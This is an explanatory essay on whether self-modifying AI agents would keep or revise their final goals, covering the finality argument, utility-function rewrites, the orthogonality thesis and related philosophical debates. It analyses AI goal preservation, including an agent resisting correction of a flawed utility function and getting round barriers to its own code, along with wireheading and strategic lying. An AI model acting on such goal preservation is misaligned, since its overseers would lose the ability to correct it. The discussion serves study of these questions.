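# Whether an agent that rewrites itself can change its goals or frame of reference

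## The question and the words it is asked in

A self-modifying agent is a system that pursues goals and can change its own memory, instructions, code, learned parameters, or objective. Writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed for about two decades over whether a capable self-modifying agent would keep its original goal. Some hold that it would never give that goal up, while others think it would eventually outgrow any goal its makers had given it, much as people outgrow their childhood aims.

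A chess program is the usual small example. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) opened a paper on self-improving systems with a chess-playing robot, and argued that even this robot would be dangerous without very careful design. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his website, gives the robot the task of winning as many games as possible against good players. For a still simpler case, suppose a program plays chess on an ordinary computer, has permission to rewrite its own source files, and programs well enough to do so. It speeds up its search and enlarges its library of openings. Could it also come to have a goal other than winning, such as playing pretty games, reaching draws, or playing checkers?

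The question has two quick answers, yes and no, which don't really contradict each other because they use "can" in different senses. The answer is yes if "can" means that the program is able to make the change, since the line that scores a win is text in a file it can write to. The answer is no if "can" means that the program would have a reason to make the change, since a program that picks every action in order to win has no reason to touch that line. Both answers also leave it vague what it means for a program to want something.

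### Goals and the arithmetic of choice

An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and selects actions according to how they serve a goal. A person is an agent, and so is a chess program. Saying that the program "wants" to win means only that it selects moves in this way, not that it feels anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warned how easily people go from describing behavior this way to assuming a feeling behind it, as when they say that their car didn't want to start.

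A final goal, or terminal goal, is one an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it serves another goal. If the chess program's final goal is to win, keeping its queen is an instrumental goal, which it will abandon when sacrificing the queen wins the game. For a professional player who cares only about prize money, winning is itself an instrumental goal. Nobody disputes that instrumental goals change, and Bostrom assumes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise them as it learns more. The disagreement is only about final goals.

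Most agents with anything interesting to do have to weigh one outcome against another. Omohundro's illustration, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), is a chess player whose makers would also like it to play checkers, and which therefore needs some way of deciding between the games. Economists handle this with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher meaning better. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

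EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + …

In classical decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action a, multiply the utility U(o) of each possible outcome o₁, o₂ and so on by P(o | a), the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and add up the results. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that the theory is normative, meaning that it sets out how people ought to choose, and that people often choose otherwise.

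Suppose the chess program must choose between a sharp attack, which it estimates has a 50% chance of winning, and a quiet defence, which it estimates has a 30% chance. A win has utility 1 and any other result has utility 0. The attack scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the defence scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the program attacks.

"Anything else" treats draws the same as losses, though. The attack might lead to a draw in 10% of cases and a loss in 40%, and the defence to a draw in 65% and a loss in 5%. If the utility of a draw rises from 0 to 0.5, as in ordinary tournament scoring, the attack has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and the defence 0.3 + 0.325 = 0.625, so the program defends. Its estimates of what will happen on the board are the same as before. Changing one number in the utility function is about the smallest possible change of final goal.

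The formula ranks actions given U, but it doesn't specify where U comes from or when an agent should replace it. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend as saying that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while holding its probabilities fixed, and that the literature seems to have ignored this possibility.

### Where a goal sits

In the example, the goal was a number in a file. Treating the goal this way is convenient but misleading for many systems, because "the agent's goal" can refer to at least four things.

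The word "goal" can refer to a written objective, either a scoring rule in code or an instruction such as "win the game". It can also refer to a pattern in behaviour, meaning the goal that best predicts what the agent does across many situations. A third sense is a disposition in the agent's weights, the numerical parameters that a neural network learns. Training adjusts the weights to make moves that led to wins more likely, which produces a tendency to play winning moves, but in general nobody can point to a single weight that represents winning. Finally, a goal can be the aim the agent would endorse on reflection. This sense may matter most for people, but it does not apply to a plain chess program, which does not reflect on its aims.

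Any of these can change while another stays the same. Suppose the program picks its moves with a trained network, and its file still contains a scoring rule that only an older version used. The program can then change the value that rule gives a draw without changing how it plays. If it instead trains its network further on the games of very cautious players, its weights and play shift toward draws, while the file still gives a draw the value 0. Behaviour can also change while the objective and weights stay the same, for example if the opponents get stronger and attacks stop working. And a smoker who sincerely decides, after long thought, that he ought to quit has changed what he endorses, but he may well light a cigarette an hour later.

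Behaviour is also difficult to use as evidence of a goal because several goals usually fit the same record. A program that has met only weak opponents may have won every game within forty moves. Its record fits "win" and "win within forty moves" equally well. If it then meets a strong opponent and plays oddly at move forty-one, an observer cannot tell from the record alone whether its goal has changed or was always to win within forty moves.

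People face a version of this problem with their own goals. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. If he is right, some apparent changes in people's goals are changes in their beliefs about goals they already had. It isn't obvious how to tell the difference, or whether there always is one.

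### What an agent can rewrite, and what counts as its frame

Self-modification is a change that an agent's own actions make to its memory, instructions, code, weights or objective. If an engineer retrains the chess program overnight, that is not self-modification. The effect of a change depends a good deal on which part is changed. Adding entries to the program's opening library changes its memory and gives it more information, while speeding up its search changes its code and makes it more capable, but neither change has to affect its goal.

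Many current agents consist of a language model, which is a neural network that produces text, and a scaffold, which is the ordinary program code, prompts and tools that make the model act as an agent. Such an agent may be able to edit its notes and instructions but not its weights. Bostrom imagined software agents that change themselves more radically, by swapping memories, downloading skills and rebuilding their own cognitive architecture.

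A successor is either the agent that exists after such a change or a new agent that the original builds from scratch. The definition of "the same agent" can settle the dispute without anyone noticing. Bostrom suggests that agents which copy and rebuild themselves freely may be better distinguished by their final values than by their bodies or memories. If we apply that suggestion strictly, no agent ever changes its final goal, because an agent with a different final goal is a different agent. The dispute has content only if "the same agent" means something else, such as an unbroken chain of rewrites that starts from one program.

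"Frame of reference" is at least as ambiguous as "goal". It can mean the standard by which the agent judges outcomes, which for the chess program is the set of numbers it assigns to wins, draws and losses. It can mean the range of considerations the agent treats as relevant, which might include only the position on the board, or also the opponent's tiredness and the electricity supply. Or it can mean the concepts in which the agent describes the world, such as what it counts as a game or a good player. Müller and Cannon use the term for the range of considerations when they ask how a program could step out of the frame of the digital chessboard, and for the standard when they discuss whether anyone can step outside a utility function.

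If a chess program that has only ever considered moves discovers that it plays better with more electricity, it treats more things as relevant, but its only goal is still to win. Changes in concepts are trickier. Omohundro's robot has the goal of beating good players. If it came to classify a copy of itself, rigged to blunder, as a good player, the wording of its goal would stay the same, but quite different events would satisfy it. So the claim that an agent can change its frame of reference might be true in one sense without settling whether it is true in another.

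### What "can" means

The quick yes and the quick no about the chess program relied on different meanings of "can". In one sense, an agent can change its goal if it has the means to do so. An agent whose goal is in a file it can write to trivially has the means, while one whose goal is in weights on a server it cannot write to lacks them until it finds a way in. Some cases fall in between, since an agent may be able to alter its weights without knowing which alteration would give it the goal it has in mind.

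On another reading, the question is whether the agent would choose to make the change. Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes a popular picture in which a rational agent never selects an action that will change its goal. The usual support for this picture is what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the finality argument, that a rational agent keeps its final goal because it judges any change by that goal. The argument does not address whether the agent is able to change its goal. Its proponents also allow exceptions. Omohundro discusses some unusual systems that would want to modify their utility functions, and Bostrom describes an agent that discards part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

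The remaining reading of the question is whether an agent's goal can change by accident. The chess program rewrites its scoring routine to run faster, drops a minus sign, and from then on plays to lose. It chose the edit but not the new goal. Accidental change can also be slower, and a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given is called goal drift. An agent can resist such changes through goal preservation, which means acting to keep anything, including its own mistakes, from changing its final goal. How well it succeeds depends on its skill and circumstances as well as on what it would choose. Even a proof that an agent would never choose to change its goal would not rule out its losing that goal through a typing error.

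Writers on the two sides sometimes mean different things by "can". In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig argues that an artificial agent can come to decide for itself what its goal will be. He means that this is possible in general, not that engineers could build such an agent today. He opposes the view that an agent cannot *rationally* change its final goal. An agent that carelessly garbles its own objective would neither refute that view nor support his.

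### Definitions, theorems and observations

Claims about self-modifying agents also differ in what it would take to show them false. An analytic claim is true because of what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example that ophthalmologists are doctors, which anyone who knows the words can see is true, whereas finding out whether ophthalmologists are rich means looking at some ophthalmologists. An analytic claim about self-modifying agents is "If a self-modifying agent pursues checkmate only for the prize money, checkmate is not its final goal."

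A mathematical claim is true given the assumptions of a model. For example, suppose an agent ranks all its options, including rewrites of itself, by expected utility under its current utility function. It will not pick a rewrite that scores lower than leaving itself alone, because it always picks the option with the highest score. This proof does not establish that any particular program ranks its options this way.

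An empirical claim is one that only observation of actual systems can support or refute. An example is the claim that a coding agent with write access to its own instructions will still be working on its original task after a hundred rewrites. This may be true, but someone has to run the agent to find out.

These sentences are much harder to tell apart in an argument than on the page. "A superintelligent machine would never change its final goal" sounds like a forecast. But if its defender answers every imagined counterexample by saying that the abandoned goal can't have been final, then no counterexample can refute the claim, and it no longer predicts anything about any machine.

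In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. O. Quine (1951) objected to sorting claims in this way, holding that nobody had ever drawn the boundary between analytic truths and the rest. He argued that attempts to explain "analytic" rely on sameness of meaning, which is itself explained using "analytic". He added that people can hold on to any statement if they adjust enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. Gillian Russell (2014) counts his essay among the best-known articles in philosophy. Paul Grice, P. F. Strawson and Hilary Putnam, however, thought it unlikely that so natural a distinction would have no basis at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

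We can sort arguments about self-modification without settling this, by asking whether the conclusion follows from the writer's definition of "final goal" alone. Quine did not object to questions that are relative to a definition in this way, and he called a new term introduced purely as an abbreviation a "really transparent case" of sameness of meaning created by definition. "Final goal" is not a new term, and it brings associations from ordinary speech, so it helps to replace it with a made-up word. The encyclopedia's example of such a word is "schmuncle", which by stipulation means an unmarried uncle. If an argument about final goals works just as well with a made-up word, it rests on the stipulation. If it becomes less convincing, it also relied on something in the everyday meaning of "final goal", which needs separate support.

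Quine argued that even a stipulated definition is justified by the theory around it and can be dropped if that theory is abandoned. Putnam's example was the textbook definition of kinetic energy, which physicists revised after Einstein. That seems right, and it applies to goals as well. Someone who studies trained networks closely may conclude that "final goal" doesn't describe anything inside them well.

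## Arguments from the meaning of "final goal"

Totschnig rejects the finality argument but presents two versions of it. In the first, a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Changing that goal is an action that makes the agent less likely to achieve the goal, so the agent won't do it. In the second, only a higher goal could give an agent a reason to change its final goal. By definition, no goal ranks above a final goal, so the agent never has such a reason.

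The argument grew out of early work on making artificial agents safe. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted a machine that would stay benevolent however far it improved itself. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, so safety had to depend mostly on what the machine wants. In his best-known illustration of the argument, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and doesn't want anyone to die, so he refuses it. His ordinary objection to killing is enough reason to refuse, even if he has no special attachment to his own personality.

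*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applied the same reasoning to machines and predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to work toward its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. He considers this motive in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, but a copy with a different goal would not help it achieve its own.

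Only the first of the two versions of the argument includes a claim that might be false of a particular agent in a particular situation, namely that changing the agent's goal makes it less likely to achieve the original one.

### The argument as a rule

The first version can be written as a rule for choosing. Let U be the agent's present utility function and U′ a possible replacement. The agent adopts U′ only if

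Σ P(o | adopt U′) × U(o) > Σ P(o | keep U) × U(o)

where Σ means adding up over every possible outcome o. Both sides score the outcomes with U. The replacement matters only through the probabilities, since an agent that has adopted U′ will act differently and bring about different outcomes. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, make the condition sufficient as well as necessary: a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off by the function it has now.

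Suppose a program will run a factory for ten years, and its utility function is the number of paperclips the factory makes. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make 10 million paperclips. If it rewrites its goal to making thumbtacks, it expects to make 20 million thumbtacks, plus 50,000 paperclips from wire already in the machines. It makes this choice using its current utility function, which counts only paperclips, so it compares 10 million with 50,000 and keeps its goal.

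The rule's answer is less obvious when a rewrite is useful but risky. Suppose new control software would raise the ten-year output to 12 million paperclips, but has a 1% chance of containing a bug that turns the program into a thumbtack maker. The expected number of paperclips is 0.99 × 12,000,000 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 11,880,500, which is well above 10 million, so the program installs the software. It would do so at any risk of losing its goal below about 17%. If checks could remove the bug but would take enough time to reduce output by 100,000 paperclips, the program would run them first, since 11,900,000 is slightly more than 11,880,500. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted this sort of caution, because a rewrite that subtly alters a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standard, for the rest of its existence. But caution can also reduce output, so an agent that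 follows the rule will sometimes choose to risk its goal.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the agent has a single definite goal and that this goal governs its choices. Decision theory includes both assumptions in its definition of a rational agent, so they are true by definition within the theory, but they may be false of a particular machine. The rule also assumes that the agent can foresee what a change would do, and the prediction that the agent will keep its goal assumes that nothing else will change the goal without the agent choosing it. No definition of rationality guarantees either of these last two assumptions.

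Omohundro argues that machines will come to have definite goals even if they start without them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive around in circles forever, spending money on each leg and never ending up better off by his own standards. Other agents can also exploit him. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for such inconsistencies in itself and remove them when doing so doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves as if it had a utility function. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt part of this forecast. An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent will lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, or adopts a policy of not betting, it has little reason to work on becoming consistent.

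Omohundro's traveller can break the circle by giving up any one of his three preferences, and his favourite city will depend on which one he gives up. He can't use the rule to choose, because it compares options by a utility function and he doesn't have one yet. So the process that is supposed to give a machine a definite goal may itself involve a choice among goals, which the finality argument doesn't cover.

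A goal can also be definite without governing every choice. The factory program might use its paperclip count to schedule production while a separate routine installs whatever software updates arrive. The program would then install the thumbtack update without comparing 10,000,000 with 50,000.

Goals stated in words raise another problem. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal means. Suppose the goal is to fill an order for 1,000 paperclips. One rewrite gives a 60% chance of making all 1,000 and otherwise produces none. Another gives a 50% chance of making all 1,000 and otherwise produces 990. The first is better if promoting a goal means making its achievement more probable, but the second may be better if coming close counts. The words "fill the order" leave this open,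 whereas a utility function settles it by assigning a value to making 990 paperclips.

The argument depends on foresight. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows what it does, and he might take it if it were labeled "vitamin C". The rule uses the agent's own probability estimates, so if the factory program puts the chance of the bug at 1% when it is really 40%, it can follow the rule perfectly and still quite likely end up making thumbtacks. The goal must also cover the future. A program whose goal is only to make paperclips this hour has no reason to preserve that goal for the next hour.

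The rule doesn't cover changes that nobody chose, like the chess program's dropped minus sign. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. He treats this as a reason for the agent to write down its utility function explicitly and guard it.

Some philosophers reject the argument even for an ideal agent with perfect foresight. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. For example, a program might have the goal on Monday of shipping 1,000 paperclips on Friday, drop that goal on Tuesday, and ship nothing on Friday. It did everything the goal required on Monday, and it isn't neglecting the goal on Friday because it no longer has it. A defender of the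 finality argument will answer that the program made its mistake on Tuesday, when it still had the goal and took a step that it could see would lead to fewer paperclips.

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. They hold that their opponents are entitled to appeal only to means-rationality.

A program built to rate every option by its current goal, including the option of dropping that goal, will not drop it. Whether a program built differently would be irrational to drop its goal is a separate question, and the answer wouldn't help anyone predict what either program will do.

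### When changing the goal serves the goal

The rule permits a change of goal whenever the change serves the old goal better, and both Omohundro and Bostrom describe such cases. Omohundro gives the artificial example of a system whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero. Such a system does best by overwriting the stored function. In his second case, a system deletes rarely needed parts of its utility function to save storage. In his third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a term to its utility function that values revenge even when revenge leaves the agent worse off. It then shows the new function to a potential attacker to deter an attack.

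Bostrom has a similar list. An agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, because they won't make deals with it otherwise. It might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other agents who care what its goals are. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes do better by U if it replaces U with U′, because keeping U and only behaving as it would under U′ isn't always enough. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot you, and to destroy everything you value, unless your utility function changes. Pretending to have changed wouldn't work, because the scanner would detect it. They suggest that in most cases of this kind, the agent must care how others will treat it, and the others must be able to see at least part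 of its utility function.

The mathematician Häggström (2021) gives a clear example in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its source code. It orders the captive to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the captive refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If the captive obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

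Even if the factory program could refuse safely and make its 10 million paperclips, it would do better to obey if it thought the chance of its captor keeping the promise was more than one in ten billion. Häggström notes that the example works under causal decision theory, which rates actions by what they cause, and under evidential decision theory, which rates them by what they are evidence for. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach motivated partly by the hope that an agent could make itself immune to blackmail.

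The ultimatum is a counterexample to both versions of the finality argument. The first version assumes that changing the goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it, but here the change leads to more paperclips. The second assumes that only a higher goal could justify the change, but the captive has no higher goal, and its goal of making paperclips justifies its own replacement. Only the rule still holds, and it is weaker than "never".

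Miller and colleagues work through less dramatic cases. In one, an agent promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Suppose her cooperation would gain the agent 10,000 paperclips and rewarding her would lose it 3,000. Once Alice has cooperated, the agent has no reason to reward her. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't cooperate, and the agent gains nothing. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 5,000 paperclips, it will prefer to reward her. Alice then cooperates, and the agent ends up 7,000 paperclips ahead by its original utility function.

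The agent should not necessarily make itself honest in everything. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. An agent that cannot lie will say so when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If destruction of the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, the honest agent loses 50 on average, while an agent that everyone knows might lie loses 10.

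A series of these changes can also lead to a result the agent would never have accepted at the start. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximizer. To trust each other, both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to each product. A third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless the allies adopt its preferences. Suppose that war would leave 10 units of each product, and that giving in would leave 50 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared function, war scores 10 and giving in scores 25, so the allies give in. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Both changes followed the rule, but by the agent's original function the second was a disaster, because it left no paperclips when war would have left 10 units.

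So the rule protects a goal for one step at a time. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could have protected itself at the first step by adding a clause to its new function that forbade any later change that was worse by its original function. But with that clause, its ally would have less reason to trust that it valued thumbtacks. They also argue that where many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources, fail to coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind, each will give up more and more of its original goal to influence the others. That conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions, and an agent far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason to change.

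### Lindenfors's question

In all of these cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so gets it more of what it already wanted. People who doubt the finality argument usually have a different kind of goal change in mind. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond paperclips, see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure, and switch.

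Häggström answered that a machine which did this would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, and then pursuing that one. On this account, the machine Lindenfors described kept the same final goal throughout, because the switch was part of that goal.

The trouble is that the same answer is available whatever a machine does. Suppose the factory program makes paperclips for three years, restores wetlands for the next three, and then makes thumbtacks. Nobody has threatened it or tampered with it. An observer might say that it has changed its final goal twice. A defender of the finality argument can reply that it has had one goal all along, which we can write as a utility function:

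U* = paperclips made in years 1–3 + hectares of wetland restored in years 4–6 + thumbtacks made from year 7 on

The program has been pursuing U* since the day it started, and U* has never changed. If it makes umbrellas in year 9, the defender can add another term to U*. A utility function like this can be built for any agent by assigning utility 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history. Under that function, no agent has ever made a wrong choice or changed its goal.

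Suppose the factory's owner wants to know, at the end of year 8, which materials to order. One fixed utility function that fits the record has the program making thumbtacks forever, while another that fits equally well has it switching to umbrellas the next morning. Knowing that the program's final goal will never change doesn't help the owner, because in this sense the goal stays the same even if the program switches to umbrellas.

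The test with a made-up word gives the same result. Let an agent's "glorp" be whatever standard it never chooses to give up. By definition, no agent ever chooses to give up its glorp, but this leaves open whether a paperclip maximizer has a glorp at all and, if it does, whether that glorp has anything to do with paperclips. The online essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* raises a related objection. It argues that describing its robot as wanting to minimize the colour blue was a mistake in the first place, and that assigning the robot a more complicated utility function doesn't correct it.

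Redescribing a goal is sometimes reasonable, though. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where politicians fight over which side of the road people should drive on, although both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. A politician who changes sides after seeing the accident figures has kept her final goal, and we can check this, because she should change back if the figures do. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it proves the conjecture, its behaviour changes but its utility function doesn't need to. The utility function already included this condition, so anyone who read it could have predicted the switch.

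Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own measure of success, is a harder case. For instance, a chess robot might stop playing and simply increase the register that counts its wins. Miller and colleagues say that we were then mistaken about the robot's final goal, which was to increase the number in the register all along. That may well be right, and an engineer could support it by finding in the code, before anything went wrong, that the robot rates its options by the register. Someone who infers it only from the tampering has found another term for U*.

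Häggström's switching clause doesn't specify a measure of worthiness, only a note in square brackets to include one. With a measure, the clause could be used to predict which goals the machine would switch to and when, but as written it fits any switch. Häggström later concedes that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. He says that assumption could fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on. He doubts that such truths exist, but he doesn't claim that the meaning of "final goal" rules them out.

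### Agents with goals that someone wrote down

The best defence of the finality argument is that it was never meant to show that every machine has a fixed goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro states goal preservation as a conditional: if an agent aims to play good chess and would play less of it after a change of goal, it has reason to resist the change. Redescription isn't needed to protect this claim, because the conditional doesn't apply if a machine has no such goal or if changing the goal would lead to more chess.

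For some designs, an engineer can check whether the rule applies. Suppose she writes a program with an explicit utility function, a planner that uses this function to rate every available action, including edits to the program's own code, and a world model good enough to predict what those edits would do. She can then read the goal in the source file instead of guessing it from behaviour, and she can test the rule's predictions. The program should reject the thumbtack rewrite, install the faster software, and spend resources on the checks. If it adopts the thumbtack goal with nothing to gain in paperclips, some part of the design doesn't work as she thought. Mathematical proofs of goal preservation concern idealized agents of this sort.

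The conditional is useful to her before she runs anything. A mistake in the utility function may be hard to correct later, since the program will have a reason to resist the correction. Omohundro doubts that she could prevent this by blocking the program's access to its own code, because a capable system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Even if she gave it an aversion to modifying itself, it might build another program to do the modified computations. He also recommends defining the chess robot's utility by the games it wins rather than by the number in its register, so that it gains nothing by changing the number.

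These arguments don't establish that engineers can build such an agent. Bostrom says we could predict a superintelligent agent's behaviour from its designers' intentions if they succeeded in giving it a goal that it stably pursues, so he assumes stability. Nobody has written a trained neural network's goal in a file, so we would have to study the network itself to find out whether its designers have succeeded.

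An engineer might also want a machine that does revise its goal. Yudkowsky described a perfectly friendly AI as an ideal, without claiming that anyone could reach it. This AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy to build it on. This is close to the machine that Lindenfors asked about. To build it, an engineer would have to work out how a machine should tell that one goal is worthier than another, and fill in the square brackets in Häggström's clause with the answer.

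## Arguments from the meaning of "intelligence"

Some philosophers think that judging goals is part of being intelligent, so they doubt that an engineer would need to tell a machine what makes one goal worthier than another. On their view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would examine its original goal and drop it if it was a poor one.

Müller and Cannon reach this view while examining an argument that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. They give it two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are true, a machine beyond human control might pursue a goal incompatible with human survival.

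Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, a human-like ability across practically all domains, but greater. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from them.

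Müller and Cannon argue that using a single meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't save the argument, whichever meaning is used. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they don't see how the machine becomes dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and isn't dangerous. If both are about general intelligence, they don't believe the orthogonality thesis. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, so an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same.

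They don't conclude that AI is safe, since a powerful instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly. Their claim about general intelligence bears on self-modification because it implies that a mind intelligent enough to rewrite itself thoroughly would also be inclined to reconsider its goals.

### Widening the frame

Müller and Cannon use "frame" to mean a range of relevant considerations. In this sense, a chess program that starts to think about its electricity supply has stepped out of a frame. They quote Douglas Hofstadter's remark that intelligence can always jump out of the task it is performing and survey what it has done.

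They illustrate this with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. His problem is roughly the same all day, which is to fight and stay alive. A general has to keep working out what the problem is. As the battle changes, different things become important, and she may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

A machine that could take over the world would have to be more like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame to include power stations and its opponent's psychology could not also widen it to include its own goals. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent to lose. Yet they seem to deny that it could think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it,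 other things being equal, or that some things matter more than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

But the general's example doesn't quite prove their point. However often she redefines her problem, she is still trying to win the war, so she has changed only her instrumental goals. The same may be true of their example of an adult who lets a young child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. The adult probably never had beating the child as a final goal.

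A less arbitrary way to draw the line is also available, which is to count something as relevant if it affects how well the program achieves its current goal. Suppose a chess program expects to win 80% of its games with its present electricity supply and 90% with a better one. The supply is relevant because it changes the number of wins. The program's goal is relevant too, because an edit that made it play for draws might cut its wins to 20%. The program therefore has a reason to think about its goal and a reason to leave it alone. It can widen its frame to consider any number of things while judging all of them by the same standard.

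Müller and Cannon could reply that this isn't the reflection they had in mind, because the agent never questions the standard it judges by. That seems fair, but they would then need to show that an agent that considers everything also comes to judge by a new standard.

### Häggström's four cases

Müller and Cannon list four ways a generally intelligent agent might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but not do so. It might reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. They think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

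Häggström immediately rejects two of the listed cases. A superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability that people have, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. An agent that revised its goals but didn't act on the new ones makes no sense to him, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

He is less sure whether such an agent would reflect on its final goal, though it would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals. He thinks the answer may depend on details of its design. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a more intelligent machine would do so even more, but he admits that this is a wild extrapolation.

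That leaves an agent which reflects on its final goal and keeps it. Häggström thinks this would normally happen, for the reason given in the finality argument, with exceptions such as threats from a more powerful agent.

People revise their goals, which shows that a generally intelligent being *can* do so. But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so to refute it, Müller and Cannon would have to show that a generally intelligent agent with a stable, bizarre goal could not exist. Häggström gives a reason why an agent that judges goals by its current goal would keep that goal. Neither side has shown that general intelligence always comes with one particular way of judging goals.

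### Considering a thought and acting on it

Häggström distinguishes two things Müller and Cannon might mean when they say that some thoughts are not accessible to AlphaGo+++. A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Anything people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, so the machine can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

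Strong accessibility can decrease as intelligence grows. Häggström's example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese, which a machine becomes less likely to accept as it gets smarter, because the proposition is false. He then argues that the proposition about promises is also false from the Go program's point of view. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so keeping the promise isn't better if the number of wins is the same either way.

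This is a weak point in his reply. A superintelligent machine would know that people who say keeping a promise is better aren't making a claim about Go. It could understand what they mean, perhaps even agree, and carry on as before. Häggström himself describes something like this. If "negative utility" means breaking the Ten Commandments, he expects the machine to agree that killing everyone has negative utility, and then to ask why it should care.

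*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) bases its whole answer on this last point, which makes the answer stronger. In Dung's reading, the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but leaves open whether intelligence and moral reasoning go together. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers while caring only about paperclips. It could reconsider its goal but would usually have no motive to change it.

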